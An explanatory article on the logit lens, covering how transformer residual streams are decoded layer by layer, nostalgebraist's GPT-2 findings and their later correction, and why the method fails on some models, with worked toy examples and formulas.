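# The Logit Lens and the Decoding of Transformer Layers

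## What happens inside a transformer between input and prediction?

The logit lens is a method for reading the intermediate states of a language model, a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020) described it in *interpreting GPT* after experiments on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Such a model passes its input through dozens of layers and normally makes its prediction from the output of the last one. The logit lens applies the same prediction step to the outputs of earlier layers. Interpreting the results requires knowing what the layers do to text and what researchers could already learn about them with other methods.

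### From a token to the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. For any sequence of tokens, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

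Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each actual next token in a huge body of text. The training objective scores only the final output, so any order in what the intermediate layers compute is a by-product.

GPT-2 and most language models since are decoder-only transformers, so the computation at each token can use that token and earlier ones but not later ones. Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page on interpretability, gives the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a good model continues with "trumpet". The prediction forms at the position of the last token, "the", so that is the token to track.

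The model first looks up "the" in an embedding matrix, a table with one vector per vocabulary token. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The result, $h_0$, contains no information about Miles Davis or music, and it would be the same if any other three tokens came before "the".

Then come the layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position it may look at, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns these products into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. The head's output is a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values:

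$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

An attention head at "the" might place most of its weight on "Davis" and so copy information about the musician to that position. The feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that a whole layer amounts to

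$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $l$ is the layer number, $h_l$ is the vector that enters the layer at a given position, $F_l(h_l)$ is what the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks add to it, and $h_{l+1}$ is the vector that leaves. Because of attention, $F_l$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, though the notation omits this.

Applying the equation over and over gives the state after all $L$ layers as a plain sum:

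$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

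Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour, so inspecting coordinate 812 of $h_l$ is unlikely to be informative. They also note that far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. A single feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model the ratio is a hundred to one. They expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret, and they prefer to trace the separate contributions instead of studying the sum, which is what the logit lens decodes.

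### From the last vector to a probability

After the last layer, a final normalization brings $h_L$ to a standard scale. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary token. Each row yields one number, the token's logit:

$$z = W_U \,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

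$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "trumpet", "piano" and "the", with logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities would be 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

GPT-2 uses the transpose of its embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix, while many other models learn a separate one. In either case, the unembedding matrix has to score candidates for the next token. Despite its name, it does not simply undo the embedding, which would return the current token. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers, only the two matrices. At best, such a model can store which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

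Comparing the predictions of two layers means comparing distributions over 50,257 tokens. The crudest method is to compare only the top guesses. Comparing a token's rank in each layer gives more information. A token's rank is its position when all logits are sorted from highest to lowest, so "piano" in the example has rank 2. If "trumpet" climbs from rank 30,000 to rank 3 between two layers, the prediction has changed substantially, though the top guess may be the same.

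KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log_2 \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

which gives the answer in bits, and is zero only when the two agree everywhere. With two tokens, let $P$ be 90/10 and $Q$ be 50/50. Then $D_{KL}(P \| Q)$ is about 0.53 bits, while $D_{KL}(Q \| P)$ is about 0.74. So the order matters, and KL divergence is not a distance. It also breaks the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. This caught out nostalgebraist, who had pictured the model's guess as travelling along a path from input to output and added a correction after a reader pointed out that KL divergence measures no such path.

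### Reading a layer and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, the vectors the network computes between input and prediction. For example, a linear classifier might be trained to predict from $h_{10}$ whether the current word is a noun. If it succeeds on words outside its training data, $h_{10}$ contains information about whether a word is a noun, in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

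The network may not use that information. Finding out requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation during a run and measures the effect on the output. In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, for example by setting one attention head's output to zero, and checks whether the probability of "trumpet" falls. In patching, the researcher saves an activation from the run on "Miles Davis plays the", inserts it at the same place in a run on "Yo-Yo Ma plays the", and checks whether "trumpet" becomes more probable relative to "cello".

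### How researchers studied layers before 2020

Probes came into wide use through image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers at many points in a network and trained each one to predict the image's correct label, without changing the network. One network they tested was ResNet-50, an image classifier that, like a transformer, adds each layer's output to a running state. The probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

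A layer can't add information about the input image; it can only preserve or lose what is already there. Alain and Bengio argue that depth changes how usable that information is. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

Some of what a probe finds does not come from training, however. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small handwritten-digit recognition network whose weights were still random. The same problem arose in work on language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, that many early probing methods seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones, which led to demands for better baselines, including the control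 tasks used in later work.

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the best-known layer-by-layer study of a language model from this period. It examined BERT, a Google transformer that learned to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. Tenney and colleagues froze the model and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. For each task, they gave a series of probes access to one more layer at a time and measured how much each extra layer improved the score. On average, the probes could identify parts of speech earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at early layers labelled Toronto a place. After later layers had identified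 Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the probes changed the label to an organization, meaning the sports team.

Tenney and colleagues caution that a pattern may exist even if a probe misses it, and that finding one "does not tell us how it is used".

Attention maps seemed to offer a more direct view, since the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are part of the computation and need no extra training. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT model. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset. But in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment, and a gradient test indicated that changing this attention would barely alter the output. They guess that a head attends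 to this token when its function doesn't apply to the input.

GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found that 57% of attention in the small GPT-2 went to the first token of the sentence, and they excluded this attention as uninformative. The remaining attention matched grammatical dependencies best in the middle layers. The head with the best match attended to the previous word almost regardless of content. Neighbouring words are often grammatically related, so a head could have the best match without being sensitive to grammar.

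Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they do not, partly because one can often find quite different weights that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, and so treated each weight as independent. Even if Wiegreffe and Pinter are right, an attention weight shows where information came from but not what the model expects to come next at that point.

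Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, came closest to that question. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture and data on different tasks, including next-token prediction. At each layer they sorted the vectors of frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster carried about the current input token and the correct output token. In the next-token model, information about the input shrank from layer to layer while information about the next token grew. A model trained to fill in masked words first lost information about the current token, then recovered it in the top two layers. A single token's vector can recover lost information because attention can bring it in from other positions, although a layer as a whole cannot, for the reason Alain and Bengio gave.

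### Two meanings of "bottom-up"

In Voita and colleagues' title, "bottom-up" refers to the order of the layers, from input to output. In this field, the word also describes a style of research. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, call an analysis bottom-up if it starts from a network's parts, such as neurons, layers and connections, and works towards an account of what they compute. They call it top-down if it starts from a high-level concept and searches the network for it, and they count probing as top-down.

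A study can be bottom-up in one sense but not the other. Tenney and colleagues worked through BERT from the lowest layer to the highest, which is bottom-up in layer order, but they used a list of concepts that linguists had drawn up long before, which is top-down in method. From here on, "bottom-up analysis" means analysis that starts from components, and any reference to layer order is explicit.

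### What the model itself would predict

nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens with the remark that earlier work on transformers had looked mostly at attention. That is too narrow as history. By 2020 probing was a busy field, and so was the search for single neurons that track sentiment or syntax, as Saphra and Wiegreffe document. There was a real gap all the same. A probe reports what a *new* classifier can extract from a layer after training on the right answers. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a course chapter on these methods, add that probing takes a separate classifier for every layer and a set of labels fixed in advance, and that the results may therefore not reflect how the model does its own task. Voita and colleagues did measure information about the next token, but as an average over millions of occurrences, and about the correct token, where the model may well have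 been heading for a wrong one.

None of these methods could take one prompt and list the tokens that the model's own output step would rank highest at layer 20. $W_U$, which is already part of the model, makes this possible because $h_{20}$ has as many entries as $h_L$.

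## What is the logit lens, and what did it show in GPT-2?

The logit lens takes the residual-stream vector at an intermediate layer and puts it through the model's output step as if no layers remained. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

They treat $h_l$ as a row vector, so the unembedding matrix goes on the right and has one column per token, but the arithmetic is the same as for the model's final logits. LayerNorm, the normalization GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant.

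The formula follows from the sum that makes up the residual stream. Starting from $h_l$, the model's actual logits are

$$z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)\, W_U$$

and the lens sets the sum to zero. Its output is therefore the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model once on a prompt and save the residual-stream vector at every position after every layer.
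2. Pick a layer and a position, and apply the final normalization to the saved vector.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix to get one logit per vocabulary token.
4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

The distributions at one position, from the first layer to the last, form that position's prediction trajectory. After the last layer, the lens gives the model's real output, because there are no updates left to drop. GPT-2 predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, so researchers usually lay out the results as a grid of layers against positions.

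### A three-token example

Suppose a model's residual stream has two dimensions and its vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "London" and (0, 2) for "the". The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The example leaves out normalization because, with only two entries, LayerNorm would turn almost any vector into roughly (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before applying its learned scale and bias.

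After layer 1 the state is (0.2, 1.0). The logit for "Paris" is 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.0 = 0.4. The same calculation gives 1.2 for "London" and 2.0 for "the". Softmax turns these logits into 12%, 27% and 61%. The table shows the results for all three layers, with the rank of "Paris" and the KL divergence of the final distribution from each layer's distribution.

| Layer | State | Logits: Paris, London, the | Probabilities | Rank of "Paris" | KL divergence (bits) |
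|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 | .12, .27, .61 | 3 | 1.93 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.9) | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | .30, .33, .37 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 3 | (1.8, 0.2) | 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 | .80, .16, .03 | 1 | 0 |

Between layers 1 and 2, the probability of "Paris" more than doubles and the KL divergence falls by more than half, but the top guess is still "the" and the rank of "Paris" doesn't change. The same trajectory can seem to change suddenly or gradually depending on the measure, which is a good reason to look at more than one measure.

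### GPT-2 reads about GPT-3

*interpreting GPT* uses all three measures. Its main examples come from the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers and 1,558 million parameters. The test text is part of the abstract of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. GPT-2 can't have memorized the abstract, because it appeared the year after the model did. The plots cover two consecutive stretches of ten tokens, and the model could attend to all of the abstract that came before them. In one small departure from the formula, nostalgebraist decoded the vectors after normalization but before LayerNorm's learned factors and constants were applied.

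The first set of plots shows the top guess at every other layer. Many early guesses were wrong but sensible. The abstract contains the phrase "an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters". After "GPT-3, an", the top guess at some layers was "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", the guess was first "oreceptor", making "autoreceptor", and in later layers became the correct "oregressive". The guesses move towards the model's final answer even when that answer is wrong. After "175", the guess went from "million" to a comma, which was also the model's final answer, although the right token was "billion".

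The second set shows the rank of the model's final top guess at each earlier layer. In most cases, the number of serious candidates had dropped sharply by the middle layers, though their order and probabilities could still be off. The third set, which uses KL divergence, also shows the intermediate distributions gradually approaching the final one, often coming close to it long before the last layer.

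From these plots, nostalgebraist described three phases that the guesses usually go through. Very early layers sometimes decode to nonsense, such as "Garland" in the post's example. Then come shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. Some positions skip a phase. Odd early guesses like "Garland" turned out to be common. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the lens's early top guesses in this model and three others were mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent.

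Twenty positions from one abstract and a handful of other prompts are enough to demonstrate the method but not to establish how often each pattern occurs. nostalgebraist published the code in a notebook so readers could try other texts. Later studies have measured prediction trajectories on much larger samples.

### The vanishing input

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so applying the logit lens to $h_0$ puts nearly all the probability on the current token. The 48 layers then have to turn this vector into one that decodes as the next token.

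nostalgebraist had expected a gradual handover, with early layers that resemble the input, late layers that resemble the output, and a flip somewhere in the middle. In the plots, the input disappeared after a single layer. Later layers almost never had the current token as their top guess. The KL divergence from the final output, which was enormous at the input, dropped at once and then declined smoothly.

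In the post, nostalgebraist concludes that GPT-2 immediately converts each token into a rough guess about the next one and then refines that guess using the guesses at other positions, rather than keeping its inputs and processing them step by step. More speculatively, nostalgebraist suggests that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space". One argument for this is that later positions may need a position's vector as a record of its token, but by the last layer the same vector has to predict the next token. Keeping that record for more layers leaves fewer layers for forming the prediction.

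If GPT-2 discards its inputs, it should have trouble copying a rare word from earlier in the text. nostalgebraist tested this with a prompt that begins with the statement that people sometimes mean a state of matter when they say "plasma", and continues "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but under the lens the word ranked far down until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist because the repetition is plainly visible in the input, yet the model seemed to scramble it and recover it later by some other route.

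*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a mechanism that could perform this kind of copying, though it does not discuss the plasma prompt. The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of the first "plasma" also records that "say" came before it. At the second "say", the other head, called an induction head, attends to the position after the earlier "say" and raises the probability of the token there, "plasma". Feucht, Todd and colleagues, in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of individual tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

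On this account, nothing at the second "say" needs to resemble "plasma" until the induction head copies the word from its original position through attention. That explains much of the puzzle, but not why GPT-2 copied the word so late. The delay may be normal for copying tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that early and middle layers may give a flat distribution on these tasks, with a specific prediction appearing only in the last few layers.

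### The correction

The mechanism also requires the first "plasma" to remain at its own position until a later head reads it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-2 discards inputs immediately, and nostalgebraist soon qualified the claim. Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output.

The new plots still had a jump after the first layer, but it was far smaller. They also showed the current token's rank at each later layer, which was often in the hundreds or thousands. That is fairly near the top of 50,257 tokens, since a token unrelated to the vector would rank around 25,000 on average. The first occurrence of "plasma" was strikingly well preserved.

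nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve tokens that are rare or surprising, so that later layers can copy them. The evidence for this was mixed. The tokens "G" and "PT" were not especially well preserved at their first appearance in the abstract, though they should have been surprising. Three commas in the same passage had very different trajectories, so context must matter as well as the token's identity.

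The original comparison was misleading because a first layer that merely blurred the input, without predicting anything, would also have produced a steep drop in KL divergence. KL divergence becomes very large when one distribution gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the other. At the input, nearly all the probability is on the current token, so the final output's divergence from it went well beyond 30, where nostalgebraist had cut off the plots' colour scale. If the probability were instead spread evenly over all 50,257 tokens, which would predict nothing, the final output's divergence from that distribution could not exceed $\log_2 50{,}257$, or about 15.6 bits.

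Some change at this point is unsurprising in any case, since the first attention block is the first chance to add any context.

Other models behave more as nostalgebraist originally expected. Belrose and colleagues applied the lens to BLOOM and OPT-125M, two language models released in 2022, and found that its top guess was often the current token in more than half the layers. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026), Lys, Gripon and colleagues looked for the switch from current token to next token in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer Google model that, like GPT-2, shares one matrix between input and output. On a Wikipedia passage, the lens mostly returned the current token in layers 0 to 6, then words with no clear relation to the text, and from about layer 18 plausible next tokens. For the word "musical", it returned "musical" up to layer 20 and then "instrument".

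To check that the passage was typical, they ran 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and counted how often the current token and the next token appeared among the lens's top five. The balance shifted from the current token to the next around layer 17, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Similarity measures showed comparable transitions in a Llama and a Mistral model, though at different depths. So the immediate disappearance of the input that the lens shows in GPT-2 does not hold for transformers in general.

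### Hidden from the lens, but not lost

Information about the input is still present in GPT-2's vectors even when the logit lens does not reveal it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer, different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. For any two prompts, the difference between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a type of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only for a vanishingly small set of weights. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They also show that ordinary training does not push the weights into the exceptional set.

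They also recovered prompts in practice. Their algorithm requires the model and the vectors at every position of one layer. It works from left to right. Each vector depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the algorithm can run the model on candidates for the next unknown token until the resulting vector matches the saved one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

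Much of the input can still be recovered from the last layer, even though the vector there has to serve as a prediction. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method on GPT-2 Small's last-layer states and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token web prompts exactly. Common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, caused most of the failures.

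The recovery algorithms use small differences between vectors that Voita and colleagues' clustering erases. This explains why these results seem to contradict their finding that information about the current token shrinks from layer to layer in a next-token model. It remains unclear whether GPT-2's own later layers can use such fine detail. Information can be fully present but in a form that makes it of little use, as in Alain and Bengio's example of a lion image written in hexadecimal.

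nostalgebraist had allowed for this from the start. The post calls the method a "lens" because it is one way of extracting information from the activations, and it says that they probably contain other information that logits over tokens do not reveal. The copying mechanism gives a concrete example. A note at the first "plasma" that the previous token was "say" is vital for the later copy but is not a guess about what comes after "plasma", so the lens has no good way to display it.

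The opposite error is also possible, because a token can rank highly at some layer without affecting the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this method correlational because the lens does not test what role the decoded tokens play in the computation.

### What was new

In form, the logit lens is close to the linear probes of Alain and Bengio, which compute

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

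at layer $k$. The lens replaces each layer's trained $W$ and $b$ with the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix, which are the same at every layer.

The logit lens avoids having to train a separate probe for each layer. A probe that scores all 50,257 tokens from a vector of 1,600 numbers needs about 80 million weights, so probes for 48 layers would need 3.9 billion, about two and a half times as many as GPT-2 has in total. More importantly, a trained probe may learn to do part of the task itself, in which case its success partly reflects its own training. The lens isn't trained, so when "oregressive" appears at an intermediate layer, it comes only from the vector and the model's own output step.

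The lens also needs no labels, so anyone with access to a model's activations can try it on any prompt. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave a logit-lens tutorial to thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. Nine of the ten who completed it found something potentially interesting with their own prompts. One student gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw that several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about general trends from this. It is easy to read too much into a single trajectory, including those in the 2020 post.

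Because the lens isn't trained, it can't adapt to the way each layer encodes information, as a trained probe can. It assumes that every layer uses the encoding the output step expects. A probe's failure is some evidence that the information is absent or hard to extract, but when the lens returns "Garland", the layer may have no prediction yet, or it may have a good one in a form that $W_U$ can't decode.

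## Why can a middle layer be decoded at all, and when does this fail?

Training does not force layer 20 to use the encoding that $W_U$ decodes. The logit lens works only to the extent that middle layers share a basis with the last layer, meaning that they use the same directions for the same information. Researchers have offered several explanations of why they might. Each fits part of the evidence, but none guarantees that the lens will work on a given model.

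### Small steps in a common basis

*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why a middle layer can be decoded, one of which is the residual connection. A layer outputs $h + F(h)$, so it can pass its input on unchanged by adding nothing, whereas a layer without this connection would have to learn to reproduce its input. Layers should therefore keep the basis they receive unless changing it lowers the loss.

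The other is weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, almost as if the sum of their squares were penalized. Suppose the size of an update is proportional to the weights that produce it. The penalty for one layer that makes a change of size 1 is then $1^2 = 1$, while the total penalty for ten layers that contribute 0.1 each is only $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. Training should therefore spread a change over many layers, so that late states resemble the final one.

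Measurements by Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, support this account for the second half of a network but not for the first. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems and compared each layer's output with the residual stream it was added to. In the first half, layers made sizeable changes that mostly opposed the stream's existing content, as if erasing it. Around the middle, the changes became much smaller and began to reinforce that content. At about the same depth, the lens's top five tokens started to overlap with the model's final top five. Csordás and colleagues note that the stream grows as layers add to it, so a late layer would need larger weights to have the same relative effect, and weight decay discourages large weights.

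GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which puts its first and last vectors in the same space and might keep the vectors in between there too. But sharing the matrix is neither sufficient nor necessary for the lens to work. GPT-Neo-2.7B, from EleutherAI's open replication of GPT-3, also shares the matrix, but the lens works badly on it. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, yet Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the lens's top prediction at layer 29 of 32 was correct for 99.5% of simple sums.

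Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, tested the effect of sharing more directly by comparing two training runs of OLMo-1B, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. The early layers were further from the output in the model with the shared matrix, the opposite of what we would expect if sharing helped. Even after a trained correction for each layer, the KL divergence at the input was about 9.2 bits with a shared matrix and 7.0 without. They suggest that the output step dominates the shared matrix's training early on, which leaves the first layers with input vectors shaped for predicting the output instead of representing the input. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which may explain some of the difference.

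### Refining a guess

An older explanation comes from image recognition. Removing any layer from a conventional 15-layer image classifier raised its error to about 90%, which is chance level with ten classes, while residual networks lost little. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a group of residual layers estimates the same features repeatedly, with each layer improving on the last estimate. Formally, they require each intermediate state to equal the final one on average over inputs:

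$$\mathbb{E}[h_l - h_L] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[F_l(h_l)] = 0$$

Applying the first equation to two neighbouring layers gives the second. Greff and colleagues checked the condition on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer within each stage.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a reason why training might produce such refinement. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from applying the output step directly to $h$. If the updates are small, then

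$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_k)}{\partial h_k}$$

Training lowers the left side, which encourages each update to point in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, opposite the gradient. In the image classifiers that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, the updates did point that way on average, most clearly in later layers. The first layers of some networks behaved differently and changed the state by up to twice its length. The researchers also applied the final classifier to the outputs of the last five layers, much as the logit lens would three years later. One more layer often corrected the predictions for images that the classifier had only narrowly got wrong.

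Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on a language model, Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude was far larger than chance would produce in a space of 8.4 million dimensions, so the layers do refine the prediction. But the magnitude never exceeded 0.05, which means that at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient.

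The equation also shows why refinement doesn't guarantee a readable middle layer. The first term on the right-hand side, $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$, is the logit lens's own loss at layer $l$. Training minimizes only the total, so this term can stay high as long as later updates make up for it.

### A rotation that leaves the output unchanged

nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 and still defeat the lens, if each layer began by rotating the vectors in some arbitrary way. The three-token example with "Paris", "London" and "the" makes this concrete. After layer 2 its state was (0.8, 0.9). Suppose layer 2 also turns the state by 90 degrees, to (−0.9, 0.8), and layer 3 undoes the turn.

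| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| State after layer 2 | (0.8, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.8) |
| Lens: Paris, London, the | .30, .33, .37 | .03, .15, .82 |
| KL divergence from the final output (bits) | 0.86 | 3.79 |
| What layer 3 adds | (1.0, −0.7) | (2.7, −0.6) |
| Final state | (1.8, 0.2) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| Output: Paris, London, the | .80, .16, .03 | .80, .16, .03 |

The two models behave identically, but when the rotated one is read through the lens, its prediction appears to get worse between layer 1, where the divergence was 1.93 bits, and layer 2. The rotation loses no information, because it is reversible.

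The rotated model needs larger updates. The squared lengths of the updates from layers 2 and 3 sum to 8.9, compared with 1.9 in the original model. Weight decay therefore makes such a model less likely, but training may still produce one if the rotation helps with prediction. The whole-model rotation that Elhage and colleagues described would not affect the lens, because it would also rotate $W_U$. The lens fails when layers use different bases, which is called representational drift.

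### Failures on record

In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models and found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family. A variant that keeps the last transformer layer helped:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)\big)\, W_U$$

Passing a middle layer's output through the last layer before decoding can undo a change of basis if the last layer normally does so. But the last layer then receives vectors unlike its usual input, and Belrose and colleagues found this variant of the logit lens only partly successful. They ran it on GPT-Neo-2.7B with the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

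The lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where it often returns the current token, sometimes with very high probability. This is arguably more dangerous than returning nonsense, because a reader who doesn't know about it could conclude that the model expects the token to repeat. Belrose and colleagues object more generally that the kind of information the lens extracts varies between models and between layers.

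The method also assumes that each block normalizes its own copy of the stream and adds its output to the original, as in the models described so far. Some transformers instead normalize the stream itself after each addition, so their state is not a plain running sum. Belrose and colleagues left out OPT-350M for this reason.

### How to measure bias

A lens can be wrong at individual positions without being biased. Belrose and colleagues define bias by averaging over a dataset. Let $q_l(v)$ be the probability that the lens at layer $l$ gives token $v$, averaged over all positions, and let $p(v)$ be the same average for the model's final output. The bias is

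$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l)$$

High bias means that the lens systematically gives some tokens too much probability and others too little. A lens that ignored context and returned the model's average output $p$ at every position would have zero bias, but it would be useless for any particular prompt.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers, even with the last transformer layer kept. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on average, a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them, where the average is geometric and weighted by $p$. By comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits, though the larger model has 75 times as many parameters.

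Bias affects how one can interpret a prediction trajectory. nostalgebraist described the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. A rational forecaster's beliefs should not move in a direction that others can predict, because anyone who could predict it could profit by betting. With a biased lens, the movement is predictable because tokens it underweights at middle layers will gain probability by the end. Belrose and colleagues conclude that one can't read such a trajectory as a belief changing in response to evidence.

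One likely cause is that transformer layers violate Greff and colleagues' condition that a layer's updates average to zero. The output step may then come to rely on the average update as a constant, which the lens leaves out. Suppose layer 3 in the toy model added roughly (1.0, −0.7) on every prompt. The lens at layer 2 would then underrate "Paris" every time. Adding a learned constant for each layer corrects this, and is one of the tuned lens's two parts.

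### Drift, outlier dimensions and normalization

Adding a constant would not correct a rotation. To look for changes of basis, Belrose and colleagues compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The matrices of two layers will differ if their vectors spread mostly along different directions. In Pythia 12B, layers farther apart had less similar matrices, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it.

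This measure can miss some changes. For example, reversing the sign of every vector leaves the covariance matrix unchanged but makes the most favoured tokens the least favoured.

Belrose and colleagues saw the smooth drift only after removing two outlier dimensions, which appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Outlier dimensions are directions in which the vectors vary far more than in others. Transformers often have a few of them, unevenly distributed across layers, and removing one can severely damage a model's performance. If the lens's output depends on a dimension that is large at the last layer but absent earlier, the early readings can be poor even when the rest of the vector encodes a good prediction.

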